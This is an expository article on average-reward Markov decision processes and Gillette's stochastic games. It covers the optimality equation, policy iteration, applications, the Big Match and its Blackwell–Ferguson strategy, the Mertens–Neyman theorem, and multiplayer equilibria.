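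### Why a positional policy is enough

Suppose that bounded numbers *g* and h(s) satisfy the optimality equation. Then the reward of any action in any state is at most *g* plus the current bias minus the expected next bias. If we add these inequalities over *n* steps of any policy, the intermediate biases cancel:

E[r₁ + ... + rₙ] ≤ n·g + h(s₀) − E[h(sₙ)],

where s₀ is the starting state and sₙ the state after *n* steps. The owner of the machine can therefore never expect more than 7n + 15 in *n* steps. After division by *n*, the extra term tends to 0, so no policy can have a long-run average above *g*. A policy that always takes a maximising action turns each inequality into an equality, and its average converges to *g*. Such a policy is positional, because the maximising action depends only on the state.

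Ross used this argument in the 1967 report *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models* and remarked that it makes the choice between limsup and liminf irrelevant. The choice is also irrelevant for individual plays. At each step, the actual next bias differs from its expectation by a bounded random error with mean 0. The average of these errors tends to 0 with probability 1. So, with probability 1, the limsup of the running averages is at most *g* under any policy, and the running averages converge to *g* under the maximising policy. The expected limsup and expected liminf under that policy therefore both equal *g*, unlike in the example where a coin selects one of two streams.

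To show that the equation has a solution in a finite process, we can use discounting. Let V(s) be the largest expected discounted sum from state *s*. It satisfies V(s) = max [r(s, a) + β·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)]. If we choose a reference state *z* and subtract β·V(z) from both sides, we get

(1 − β)·V(z) + [V(s) − V(z)] = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + β·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·(V(s′) − V(z))].

If the differences V(s) − V(z) stay bounded as β tends to 1, they tend to h(s) and the first term tends to *g*. For the machine with β = 0.99 and the working state as reference, the first term is 7.025 and the difference for the broken state is −15.025. Sennott states in *Average Reward Optimization Theory for Denumerable State Spaces* that in a finite process the differences stay bounded exactly when the best gain is the same from every state.

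If the best gain depends on the starting state, a single number *g* is not enough. Suppose a player must choose once between a job that pays 100 immediately and 3 per step afterwards, and a job that pays nothing at first and 5 per step afterwards. The gains are 3 and 5. *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (2022) gives the additional equation for such cases, g(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·g(s′), which rules out the first job despite the 100. The original equation, with g(s) in place of *g*, then compares only the remaining actions. A positional policy is still optimal. Sennott argues that in any finite process some positional policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, a property known as Blackwell optimality, and that this policy also has the best average. Gimbert's theorem on prefix-independent, submixing scores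 leads to the same conclusion without discounting.

A policy can have the best gain without satisfying the optimality equation. If the owner first has to install the machine for a fee of either 1 or 100, both choices lead to a gain of 7, but only the cheaper one attains the maximum in the equation. A policy that satisfies the equation can still miss some reward. Suppose that a player may wait for 0, or collect 1 once and receive 0 forever after. With g = 0, a bias of 1 before collecting and a bias of 0 afterwards, both actions attain the maximum, but a player who waits forever never collects. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among all policies with the best gain, so it collects the 1. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that every bias-optimal policy satisfies the equation and every policy that satisfies the equation has the best gain,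 but neither implication holds in reverse. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) uses bias to choose between policies with the same gain.

### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose that in state *k* the player can either stop and earn 1 − 1/*k* per step forever, or move on to state *k* + 1 for a reward of 0. The player can get as close to 1 as desired by stopping late enough, but can never earn 1, and a policy that never stops earns 0. Randomising over the stopping time does not help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1. Derman gives this example, with costs in place of rewards, and credits it to Ashok Maitra.

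The equation for varying gains has a solution here, but it leads to the worst policy. The best obtainable gain from every state *k* is 1, and stopping reduces it to 1 − 1/k. Moving on is therefore the maximising action in every state, but a player who always moves on earns nothing.

In other processes, an optimal policy exists but requires memory or randomisation. Ross describes one in which a player in state *i* can stay for one step at a cost of 1/(i + 1) or move on to state *i* + 1 at a cost of 1. A positional policy either stays forever in some state, at a positive cost per step, or keeps moving, at a cost of 1 per step. A player who stays *i* times in state *i* and then moves on incurs a total cost of less than 2 over those *i* + 1 steps, so the average cost tends to 0. The average cost also tends to 0 for a player who moves on from state *i* with probability 1/(i + 1) at each step,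 and this policy needs no memory.

In another of Ross's examples, no stationary policy is optimal, not even a randomised one. The only cost is 1 for each visit to state 0. Under every stationary policy, the process returns to state 0 after fewer than 3 steps on average, so the average cost is above 1/3. A policy that switches over time through a suitable sequence of stationary policies has an average cost of exactly 1/3.

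The limsup and the liminf can also differ, even if the player has no choices. Mayr and Munday (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives*, give the example of a single infinite path with the reward (−1)ⁿ·2ⁿ at step *n*. The running averages swing ever more widely, with liminf −∞ and limsup +∞. They also show that, in general, a player who wants to maximise the probability that the liminf mean payoff is at least 0 needs both a step counter and a record of the total reward so far. Neither is enough without the other, even with additional finite memory.

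Some processes with infinitely many states, like finite ones, have an optimal positional policy. Ross proves that one exists if costs are bounded, each state has finitely many actions, and the probability of moving to one particular state is always at least some fixed positive number, whatever the player does. A machine with infinitely many levels of wear satisfies the last condition if, at every step, it has at least a 1% chance of breaking down completely.

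### Policy iteration

Howard's best-known algorithm came out of a marketing problem at the American retailer Sears, Roebuck, which had to decide how to mail its catalogues. As Howard (2002) recalls, the model had about 50 states, with transitions every season, and the reward was the marginal profit minus the cost of the catalogues. Value iteration gave the best policy for both discounted and average reward. This policy balanced the immediate return against the effect on future states. The model predicted an increase in profit of a few percent, or several million dollars a year. Tests on a closely monitored group of customers confirmed the policy, and the results after its introduction for all customers closely matched the predictions.

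The calculations were slow on the vacuum-tube computers of the time, and Howard suspected that there was a way to go directly to the best policy. After about six months, he had developed policy iteration:

1. Start with any positional policy.
2. Find its gain and biases by solving g + h(s) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a)·h(s′) for all states, where *a* is the action that the policy takes in *s*. Set one bias to 0.
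3. In every state, switch to the action with the largest r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a)·h(s′). Keep the current action if no other is better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no action changes. The policy then satisfies the optimality equation.

If the gain of a policy varies between states, step 3 first compares the gains of the next states and uses the biases only to break ties.

Suppose the machine's owner starts with slow repair. Step 2 gives g = 46/7, h(working) = 0 and h(broken) = −120/7, or about −17.14. In the broken state, slow repair scores −2 + 0.5 × (−17.14) = −10.57 and fast repair scores −8, so the owner switches to fast repair. The second round gives g = 7 and h(broken) = −15. Slow repair now scores −9.5 and fast repair still scores −8, so the owner keeps fast repair and the algorithm stops.

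Derman proved that, when the process keeps returning to every state, the increase in gain is the sum over all states of the improvement in each state times the fraction of time the new policy spends there. The owner improves the score in the broken state by 18/7, and under fast repair the machine spends 1/6 of its time there. The product is 3/7, which is the increase in gain from 46/7 to 7. Since the gain rises with every such switch and there are only finitely many positional policies, the algorithm must stop.

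Policy iteration can nevertheless need exponentially many rounds in the number of states, as John Fearnley showed in 2010 for processes with chance. For processes without chance, Thomas Hansen conjectured that the number of rounds never exceeds the number of edges in the graph. Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij, in *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2025), found graphs that require about a third as many rounds as there are edges, which is consistent with the conjecture. Zhong and Ye then refuted it in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026). In their graphs, the successive policies follow the pattern of a binary counter. On one graph with 880 states and 2,860 edges, the gain is still below 1/120 after more than six million rounds, although the best gain is at least 8/9.

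Zhong and Ye attribute the slowness to the simultaneous changes in step 3, since every state chooses its action using the same old biases. If the algorithm instead changes only the state with the largest improvement and then recalculates, a process without chance takes at most a polynomial number of rounds in the numbers of states and edges. The exponential examples also need very large rewards. If the rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *R*, the original algorithm takes at most a constant times *N*³·*R* rounds for *N* states.

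Linear programming avoids the problem and solves any finite average-reward process in polynomial time. The unknowns are the fractions of time the process spends on each action. For the machine, these are *w* for working, *x* for slow repair and *y* for fast repair. They add up to 1, and breakdowns must be as frequent as successful repairs, so 0.2w = 0.5x + y. The largest possible average reward, 10w − 2x − 8y, is 7, at w = 5/6, x = 0 and y = 1/6.

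### Roads, stocks and queues

Arizona's highway department used a Markov model and linear programming to plan road maintenance. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes how the system chooses a maintenance policy for each mile of a 7,400-mile network. The system saved $14 million in its first year, 1980–81, almost a third of the state's preservation budget, and the paper forecasts savings of $101 million over the next four years. According to *20/30 Hindsight*, a later article on the system, the Markov process describes how traffic and weather wear down the pavement and how much repair each level of funding allows. The linear program then minimises the total cost of keeping the roads at specified standards.

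Howard's 1964 paper derives the classic rule for how much stock to order. A shop sells λ items per unit of time on average, pays *A* for each order and pays *c* per unit of time for each item in stock. When the last item is sold, the shop orders *Q* more, which arrive immediately. The state is the number of items in stock, and the average cost per unit of time is λA/Q + c(Q + 1)/2, which is lowest near Q = √(2λA/c). If the shop sells 10 items a week, and an order costs 45 and storage costs 1 per item per week, then the best order size is 30, at an average cost of 30.5 a week. Ordering 10 at a time would cost 50.5 a week.

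In queueing, the gain measures the value of each step of server time. In the access-control problem with one server, accepting a customer occupies the server for about 15.7 steps longer than rejecting one. At the best gain of about 0.41 per step, that time is worth about 6.4, so the operator should accept customers worth 8 and reject those worth 4 or less.

### Learning from data

These methods assume that the decision maker knows the transition probabilities. If not, the simplest approach is to observe a fixed number of sample transitions for every action in every state, estimate the probabilities from the observed frequencies, and solve the estimated process as if it were the real one. Zurek and Chen showed that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are *S* states with *A* actions in each, S·A·H·log(SA/δ)/ε² samples suffice, up to a constant factor, to find a policy within ε of the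 best gain with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *H* is 1 plus the difference between the largest and smallest bias of an optimal policy, and the calculation uses a discount factor close to 1. No method that fixes its samples in advance can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Halving the permitted error thus takes four times as many samples, and learning takes longer in processes where a bad starting state loses more reward. When the policy must also satisfy constraints, such as a limit on average spending, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed also depends on how much room the constraints leave. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* covers policies that must still work if the real probabilities differ somewhat from the sampled ones. The number of samples needed then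 depends on the bias ranges of both the original process and its robust version, and either range can be large while the other is small.

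## Gillette's stochastic games and the Big Match

In every finite process with a single decision maker, a positional policy attains the best long-run average. But when two players with opposite interests choose at the same time, every stationary strategy may do badly while a strategy that tracks the opponent's past choices does well. Gillette published the standard example in 1957, and in 1981 Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that every finite game of this kind has a value.

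### Games that stop

In the games Shapley introduced in 1953, each state is a table in which player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column at the same time. Every pair of choices has a positive chance of ending the game, so Shapley could score a play by its total payoff, as Thuijsman (1992) explains in *Optimality and equilibria in stochastic games*.

A small game from Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, shows how the proof works. At each step, both players choose door A or door B. If both choose A, player 1 receives nothing and they choose again. If they choose different doors, player 1 wins and receives 1 at this step and at every later step. If both choose B, player 1 receives nothing from then on. Suppose that the game stops with probability 0.04 after each step, so that it lasts 25 steps on average. Winning at once is then worth 25. If *V* is the value of the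 game before anyone has won or lost, the players face this table:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 0.96·V | 25 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 25 | 0 |

*V* must equal the value of the table in which it appears. This gives *V* ≈ 20.83, and player 1 chooses door A with probability 5/6. Player 1 then expects 5/6 × 20 + 1/6 × 25 ≈ 20.83 if player 2 chooses A, and the same amount, 5/6 × 25, if player 2 chooses B.

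To see that there is exactly one solution, put any guess in place of *V* and calculate the value of the table. This value is the next guess. If two guesses differ by *d*, the corresponding tables differ by at most 0.96·d in each entry, and so do their values. Repeating the calculation therefore shrinks all differences towards 0. Starting from 0, the guesses are 12.5, 16.4, 18.3, 19.3, and so on, up to 20.83. For a general game, Shapley's equation is

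v(s) = val [r(s, i, j) + Σ P(s′ | s, i, j)·v(s′)],

where val is the value of the table with rows *i* and columns *j*. The probabilities of the next states add up to at most 1 minus the smallest chance of stopping, which is why the differences shrink. Both players have optimal stationary strategies, which use the optimal mix of the table at each state. After *n* steps the rest of the game can matter by at most 25 × 0.96ⁿ in the example, so a player who uses the optimal mix at every step secures the full value in the end.

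### Removing the stop

In *Stochastic Games with Zero Stop Probabilities* (1957), Gillette removed the chance of stopping and scored play by its long-run average. The difference between two guesses at the game's values then need not shrink, so Shapley's argument fails.

Some games still have simple solutions. If the game with two doors never stops, player 1 can choose B with a small probability ε at each step. If player 2 always chooses A, player 1 eventually chooses B and wins. If player 2 ever chooses B, player 1 wins at that step with probability 1 − ε. Player 1 can therefore guarantee an average of at least 1 − ε, so the value is 1. No strategy guarantees exactly 1, because player 1 gets nothing against a player 2 who always chooses A unless he risks choosing B at some point. Thuijsman's *A Survey on Optimality and Equilibria in Stochastic Games* traces this pattern to Hugh Everett, who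 studied recursive games in 1957. In these games, only absorbing states, which the play can never leave, have payoffs other than 0. Everett proved that every recursive game has a value and that both players have stationary ε-optimal strategies.

Accounts of the average criterion differ in whether they use the limsup or the liminf. Thuijsman's 1992 book credits the criterion to Gillette and defines it with the liminf of the expected running averages, but adds that the limsup would also have been possible. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, describes the later solution of Gillette's most famous example as a result for the limsup. The choice does not affect the two classes of games that Gillette solved, because both players have optimal stationary strategies in them. Against a stationary strategy, the opponent faces a Markov decision process, where the best average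 is the same under the limsup and the liminf.

Gillette's first class consists of games with perfect information, in which at most one player has a real choice at each state. Both players have optimal positional strategies in these games. Gillette's proof had a gap, which Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman closed in 1969. We can prove the result by extending an argument that Renault gives for one player. For any discount factor β below 1, Shapley's equation has a solution. Each table has only one row or one column, so neither player gains by randomising and both have optimal positional strategies. There are finitely many pairs of positional strategies, and the discounted payoff of each pair is a ratio of two polynomials in β. Two different ratios agree for only finitely many β, so the ranking of the pairs stops changing once β is close enough to 1, and from there on the same pair is optimal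 for every β. As β tends to 1, the discounted payoffs tend to the long-run averages, so neither player can improve their average by switching to another positional strategy. Using memory does not help either, because the opponent's strategy is fixed and positional.

The second class consists of irreducible games, in which the play keeps returning to every state whatever stationary strategies the players use. Vrieze, in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*, proves that both players have optimal stationary strategies, which may be randomised. The proof takes a convergent sequence of strategies that are optimal for discount factors approaching 1. The limit strategies are optimal for the average payoff because, in an irreducible game, a small change in the strategies only slightly changes the fraction of time spent in each state. For example, a machine that breaks down with probability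 0.2 per step, and whose repairs succeed with probability *r* per step, is out of order for a fraction 0.2/(0.2 + *r*) of the time, which changes gradually with *r*.

### The Big Match

Gillette also gave an example, later known as the Big Match, that belongs to neither class. For eleven years it was unclear whether it had a value. Every day player 2 picks 0 or 1, and player 1 tries to predict the pick, earning 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. As soon as player 1 predicts 1, that day's payoff repeats forever.

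| | Player 2 picks 0 | Player 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 predicts 0 | 1 today, and the game goes on | 0 today, and the game goes on |
| Player 1 predicts 1 | 0 forever | 1 forever |

Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin every day. Whatever player 1 does, each prediction is right with probability 1/2, so the expected payoff is 1/2 on every day, including the days after the payoff has become permanent.

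*The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, a 2026 paper on the same game with other kinds of long-run average, shows that 1/2 is the lowest ceiling player 2 can impose. If player 1 knows player 2's strategy, player 1 can predict 0 as long as player 2 picks 1 with probability at most 1/2, and predict 1 on the first day when the probability exceeds 1/2. Player 1 then expects at least 1/2 every day. The game therefore has a value only if player 1 can guarantee nearly 1/2 without knowing player 2's strategy.

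Every stationary strategy of player 1 guarantees only 0. Such a strategy predicts 1 with the same probability *x* every day. If *x* is 0, player 2 can pick 1 every day, and player 1 is always wrong. If *x* is positive, player 2 can pick 0 every day. Player 1 then earns 1 per day at first but eventually predicts 1 and earns nothing from then on. A tiny *x* only delays the loss. With *x* = 0.001, the expected average payoff is about 0.63 after 1,000 days but only about 0.1 after 10,000, and it tends to 0.

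By Shapley's method, if the game stops with probability 0.05 after each day, its value is a total of 10, half of the 20 days that it lasts on average, and player 1 should predict 1 with probability 1/21. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman point out in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* that if both players know that exactly *k* days remain, including today, player 1 should predict 1 with probability 1/(k + 1). This secures 1/2 per day for any known length. As the stopping probability falls or the number of days grows, the probability of predicting 1 tends to 0, but the limit strategy, which always predicts 0, guarantees nothing. The proof for irreducible games fails here because the long-run effect of *x*, the daily probability of predicting 1, jumps at 0. The game goes on forever if x = 0, but ends in a permanent payoff with probability 1 if *x* is positive.

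The equation does not determine the value when the game cannot stop. A single day's payoff has no weight in the long-run average, so the row for predicting 0 contains *v* twice, and the row for predicting 1 contains 0 and 1. This table has value *v* for every *v* between 0 and 1, so every such number solves the equation.

Letting the probability depend on the day does not help either. Suppose player 1 decides in advance how likely a first prediction of 1 is on each day. Player 2 can pick 0 until the probability that this prediction is still to come falls below ε, and then pick 1 forever. Player 1 earns the permanent 1 only by first predicting 1 after the switch, which happens with probability less than ε. If player 1 never predicts 1, every day after the switch earns 0, so the expected score is below ε.

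This does not rule out strategies that use the history of play. Player 1 needs one strategy that works for every sufficiently long horizon at once, and the history helps player 1 balance the possible horizons against one another. It may seem irrelevant because the game looks the same on each day until player 1 predicts 1, and the payoffs of earlier days do not affect the long-run average. Neyman relates this to the principle of sunk costs, by which past payoffs should influence a decision only through the current state.

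### The strategy of Blackwell and Ferguson

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found such a strategy in 1968. Player 1 fixes a whole number *N* and keeps count of *k*, the number of 0s that player 2 has picked so far minus the number of 1s. On each day, player 1 predicts 1 with probability

1/(N + k + 1)².

When player 2 has mostly picked 0, player 1 has earned well by predicting 0, *k* is large, and player 1 rarely risks predicting 1. When player 2 picks 1 more often, player 1 loses on many days, but predicting 1 becomes more promising and player 1 does so with higher probability. If *k* falls to −N, player 1 predicts 1 for certain.

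The strategy guarantees a long-run average of at least N/(2(N + 1)). The last column of the table gives the number of days after which the expected average is sure to be within 0.01 of this guarantee.

| N | Chance of predicting 1 on the first day | Guarantee | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 9 | 1/100 | 0.45 | 450 |
| 49 | 1/2,500 | 0.49 | 2,450 |
| 499 | 1/250,000 | 0.499 | 24,950 |

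The proof starts from the fact that player 2 sees only predictions of 0 until player 1 predicts 1. Player 2 therefore learns nothing useful and might as well choose the whole sequence of picks in advance, perhaps at random. So we can assume that the sequence is fixed.

A play's mark after *n* days is 1 if player 1 has won the permanent 1, 0 if player 1 has received the permanent 0, and 1/2 if the game is still open. The expected mark is at least N/(2(N + 1)) for every sequence of picks and every *n*. We prove this by induction on *n*. For n = 0 the mark is 1/2, which exceeds the bound, and for N = 0 the bound is 0. For N = 3 the bound is 3/8, and player 1 predicts 1 on the first day with probability 1/16.

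- If player 2 picks 1, player 1 wins at once with probability 1/16. Otherwise *k* falls to −1, and player 1 continues exactly as if *N* were 2, with an expected mark of at least 1/3. Altogether the expected mark is at least 1/16 + 15/16 × 1/3 = 3/8.
- If player 2 picks 0, player 1 loses at once with probability 1/16. Otherwise player 1 continues as if *N* were 4, with an expected mark of at least 2/5. Altogether this is at least 15/16 × 2/5 = 3/8.

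The same calculation works for every *N*, and both cases always give exactly N/(2(N + 1)). The square in the formula makes them balance.

In a play that stays open forever, *k* never falls to −N, because player 1 would then predict 1. The number of 0s among the first *n* picks is therefore more than (n − N)/2, and player 1 earned 1 on each of those days. The running average is above 1/2 − N/(2n), so its liminf is at least the mark of 1/2. The guarantee therefore holds even for the liminf mean payoff. A similar sum over the days shows that the expected average over the first *n* days is at least N/(2(N + 1)) − N/(2n).

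Player 2 can hold player 1 to the guarantee by alternating 0, 1, 0, 1, .... With N = 9, player 1 predicts 1 with probability 1/100 when player 2 picks 0 and with probability 1/121 when player 2 picks 1. Player 1 eventually predicts 1 and is right with probability about 0.45. The attack that defeated the plans fixed in advance does badly. If player 2 picks 0 for 1,000 days and then 1 forever, player 1 avoids predicting 1 during the first 1,000 days with probability about 0.9. *k* then falls each day, and player 1 is certain to predict 1, correctly, by the time *k* reaches −9.

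Player 1 can get as close to 1/2 as desired, so the value of the Big Match is 1/2. But no strategy guarantees 1/2 itself. If player 1 never predicts 1, whatever player 2 picks, then player 2 can pick 1 every day and player 1 gets 0. Otherwise there is some finite sequence of picks after which player 1, for the first time, predicts 1 with a positive probability *p*. Player 2 can make these picks, pick 0 on the next day, and then pick by tossing a fair coin every day. Player 1 gets 0 forever with probability *p* and otherwise expects 1/2, so the expected payoff is (1 − *p*)/2.

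The count *k* can grow without limit, so the strategy needs infinite memory. Hansen and colleagues asked how little memory is enough. A strategy with finitely many memory values guarantees nothing if it ignores the date or updates its memory without randomisation. If it uses both the date and random updates, two memory values are enough for every ε > 0.

In their strategy, player 1 divides the days into blocks that slowly get longer. At the start of each block, player 1 plans to predict 1 on a randomly chosen day, or not at all. On each day before that, player 1 checks with a small fixed probability whether that day's prediction was right. If any check finds that it was, player 1 cancels the plan and predicts 0 for the rest of the block. Player 1 thus tends to predict 1 only when player 2 has been picking 1 often. The two memory values record whether the plan is still in force. Player 1 doesn't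 need to remember the chosen day, because the calendar lets player 1 decide at random each day whether that day is the one.

### The Mertens–Neyman theorem

The Big Match is an absorbing game, which means that all states but one are absorbing. Elon Kohlberg proved in 1974 that every finite absorbing game has a value. In 1981 Mertens and Neyman proved the same for all finite stochastic games with two players and zero sum. According to the statement in Mertens, Neyman and Rosenberg (2009), *Absorbing Games with Compact Action Spaces*, there is a number *v* for each starting state such that, for every ε > 0, each player has a single strategy with the following properties:

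- Over every sufficiently long finite horizon, player 1's strategy secures an expected average of at least v − ε, and player 2's strategy holds it to at most v + ε.
- The same bounds hold for the discounted payoff whenever the discount factor is close enough to 1.
- Player 1's strategy secures an expected liminf mean payoff of at least v − ε, and player 2's strategy holds the expected mean payoff, with the limsup, to at most v + ε.

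A number *v* that both players can secure in this way over all long horizons is the uniform value of the game. The strategies do not depend on the horizon, so the players need not know the game's length, provided it is long enough. Truman Bewley and Kohlberg had shown in 1976 that the values of the *n*-step games and of the discounted games converge, and *v* is also their limit.

Player 1 can secure nearly *v* even with the less favourable liminf, and player 2 can hold player 1 to nearly *v* even with the limsup, so the two versions of the game have the same value. Mertens and colleagues note that this does not extend to all stochastic games. In some games, necessarily outside the finite class, the limsup value, the liminf value and the uniform value all exist but differ.

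The strategy works like Blackwell and Ferguson's. Player 1 keeps an account *s*. At each step the account changes by the payoff received, minus the value of the next state, plus a small bonus of 4ε, but it never falls below a large fixed number. Player 1 plays the current step as in a discounted game with discount factor 1 − λ, where λ = 1/s². Good payoffs raise the account and lower λ, so player 1 gives more weight to future payoffs, and bad payoffs have the opposite effect. In the Big Match, the optimal strategy for rate λ predicts 1 with probability λ/(1 + λ), which is 1/401 for s = 20. This is close to the 1/400 that Blackwell and Ferguson's formula gives when N + k + 1 = 20.

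The proof follows the quantity *Y*, the value of the current state minus 1/s. If the payoff at some step falls short of the next state's value by *d*, the value of the state must rise by at least λd on average to make up for it, since player 1 plays optimally for rate λ. The account *s* shrinks by *d*, apart from the bonus. A decrease of *d* in *s* raises 1/s by about d/s², which is λd, so the shortfall lowers *Y* by about as much as the better state raises it. Because of the bonus, *Y* rises by at least 2ελ per step on average.

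Since *Y* is bounded, it cannot rise forever at a steady pace. The sum of all the rates λ is therefore finite with probability 1, and λ tends to 0. The account then grows without limit, so it is at its minimum only finitely often. From some point on, each change in the account is the payoff minus the value plus the bonus. Since the total change cannot be negative in the long run, the average payoff is at least the average value minus 4ε. Because *Y* never falls on average, the values stay close to *v* or above it on average.

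In a general game the value of a state also changes a little whenever λ changes, but Bewley and Kohlberg's result implies that these changes add up to a finite amount as λ tends to 0.

The general theorem requires a finite number of choices. Mertens and colleagues extended it to absorbing games with continuous payoffs and compact sets of choices, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1. It can't be extended in this way to all stochastic games, because Renault gives a simple continuous game on compact sets that has no limit value.

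Neyman's 2026 paper uses the uniform value to handle uncertainty about how much weight the players give later payoffs. The weights add up to 1 and never increase over time, as with discounting or a plain average over *n* steps. If the possible weightings are close enough together, each player has one strategy that is ε-optimal for all of them. Neyman also proves that a player can choose these strategies so that they change only gradually with the weights. In the Big Match, such strategies must depend on the history of play, although a strategy based on the date and the state is enough for any single known weighting.

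### When one player's gain is not the other's loss

In many games each player has separate payoffs and there is no common value, so the usual solution is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by doing so. Arlington Fink and Masayuki Takahashi proved independently in 1964 that every finite discounted game has an equilibrium in stationary strategies. For the long-run average, even an ε-equilibrium may require strategies that depend on past play.

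Thuijsman's survey gives an example with perfect information. Player 1 can take a safe exit, after which player 1 earns 2 and player 2 earns 1 at every step, or gamble. With probability 1/2, the gamble leads to player 1 earning 3 and player 2 losing 1 at every step from then on. Otherwise player 2 decides whether to send the play back to player 1 or keep it there for another step, and both players earn 0.

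If player 2 sometimes sends the play back, player 1 can gamble until the outcome that gives 3 comes up. Player 2 would then lose 1 per step and prefer never to send the play back. But if player 2 never does so, the gamble is worth only 1.5 to player 1, who prefers the safe exit. In that case player 2 would do better to send the play back and gain 1 per step. So no pair of stationary strategies is stable. A pair of strategies that includes a threat is stable. Player 1 always takes the safe exit, and player 2 sends the play back unless player 1 has gambled before, in which case player 2 keeps the play at 0 forever. Gambling is then worth 1.5 to player 1, less than the 2 from the safe exit.

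In 1986 Sylvain Sorin studied a version of the Big Match in which player 1's payoffs are unchanged but the game is no longer zero-sum. Player 2 earns 0 when player 1 predicts correctly, 1 when player 1 wrongly predicts 0, and 2 forever when player 1 wrongly predicts 1. Player 1 can guarantee nearly 1/2 and player 2 nearly 2/3. If player 1 eventually predicts 1 and is right with probability *w*, player 1 earns *w* on average and player 2 earns 2(1 − *w*). Both get at least what they can guarantee when *w* lies between 1/2 and 2/3. Sorin showed that these payoffs, from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3), are exactly the equilibrium payoffs for the long-run average. Every discounted equilibrium yields (1/2, 2/3) no matter how patient the players are, which is worse for at least one of them. In games that are not zero-sum, the limit of discounted equilibrium payoffs can therefore differ from every equilibrium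 payoff for the long-run average.

Discounted equilibria are still useful for constructing ε-equilibria. Vrieze and Thuijsman (1989), in *On Equilibria in Repeated Games With Absorbing States*, prove that every two-player absorbing game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. They take a limit of stationary discounted equilibria as the discount factor approaches 1. If the limit strategies lead to an absorbing state with certainty, the players follow them for a long time and punish each other if play has not ended by then. If the limit strategies never end play and both players earn enough, each player punishes any lasting difference between the frequencies of the other's choices and those prescribed. By the law of large numbers, a player who follows the prescribed strategy will almost never trigger a punishment. In the remaining case, the construction separates the choices that can end the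 game from those that cannot.

Nicolas Vieille extended the result to all finite two-player stochastic games in 2000. Flesch and Solan describe his proof as having two steps. One step treats games in which payoffs are 0 except in absorbing states, player 2's payoffs in absorbing states are positive, and player 2 can ensure that play reaches one of them. The other step reduces every two-player game to games of this kind. Vieille's strategies, like those of Mertens and Neyman, work over all sufficiently long finite horizons.

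In 2022 Flesch and Solan proved that an ε-equilibrium exists in every finite two-player stochastic game whose payoffs are bounded, Borel and prefix-independent. This covers the limsup and liminf mean payoffs and many payoffs that are not computed from rewards. Vieille's proof relies on near-optimal strategies that stay close to a stationary strategy, so a player can detect deviations by counting the opponent's choices. For general payoffs, near-optimal strategies may depend on the whole history, and counting is not enough. Flesch and Solan instead test for deviations with Lévy's zero-one law. By this law, the conditional probability of an event given the play so far tends, with probability 1, to 1 if the event occurs and to 0 if it does not.

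### Three or more players

With three players, an equilibrium may require the players to take turns. In an example from Thuijsman's survey, each player decides every day whether to quit, and everyone earns 0 until somebody does. The game then ends and the final payoffs repeat forever. If one player quits alone, that player gets 1, the next player in the cyclic order 1, 2, 3 gets 3, and the remaining player gets 0. If players 1 and 2 quit together, players 1 and 3 get 1 each and player 2 gets 0. The payoffs for the other pairs follow the same cycle, and if all three quit, everyone gets 0.

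In one equilibrium, player 1 quits with probability 1/2 on the first day, player 2 on the second, player 3 on the third, and so on in turn. The expected payoffs are 1 for the player whose turn it is, 2 for the next player, and 1 for the third. The player whose turn it is and the third player each expect 1 whether they quit or wait. The next player would expect only 1/2 from quitting early, because the payoff is 0 if both quit and 1 if the early player quits alone. All equilibria of this game are cyclic in this sense, and no stationary ε-equilibrium exists.

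Nobody knows whether every finite stochastic game with three or more players has an ε-equilibrium for the long-run average. Neyman lists it as open in 2026, and *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025) describes it as one of the main open problems in game theory. Researchers have proved existence for several classes, including games with perfect information and any number of players (Thuijsman and T. E. S. Raghavan, 1997) and absorbing games with three players (Eilon Solan, 1999). Solan and Vieille showed in 2002 that every finite game has a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which a mediator sends the players private recommendations as the game proceeds.

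The 2025 paper by Solan and Vieille covers absorbing games with any number of players in which everyone earns 0 until the game ends and a positive amount afterwards. Two combinations of choices that keep the game going belong to the same group if the players can get from one to the other by changing one player's choice at a time without ending the game. The main theorem requires that no group consist of all the combinations of some set of choices for each player. For example, suppose that each of two players can wait or push, and that the game ends only if both push. The combinations that keep the game going are wait–wait, wait–push and push–wait. They form one group, but it lacks push–push, so the theorem applies. Every group that meets the requirement contains a combination from which several players can end the game by changing their choices together, although the game would go on if only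 some of them changed. This is never possible in a group that the theorem excludes.

*Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (2026) treats games in which each player decides at every step whether to stop, while random information about the payoffs keeps arriving. Eran Shmaya and Solan proved in 2004 that every such two-player game has an ε-equilibrium. The new paper extends this result to all three-player games, and to games with any number of players if, roughly speaking, no single new piece of information ever has positive probability. Without this condition, the question is open for four or more players.

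## Mean payoff compared with discounted, total and overtaking payoffs

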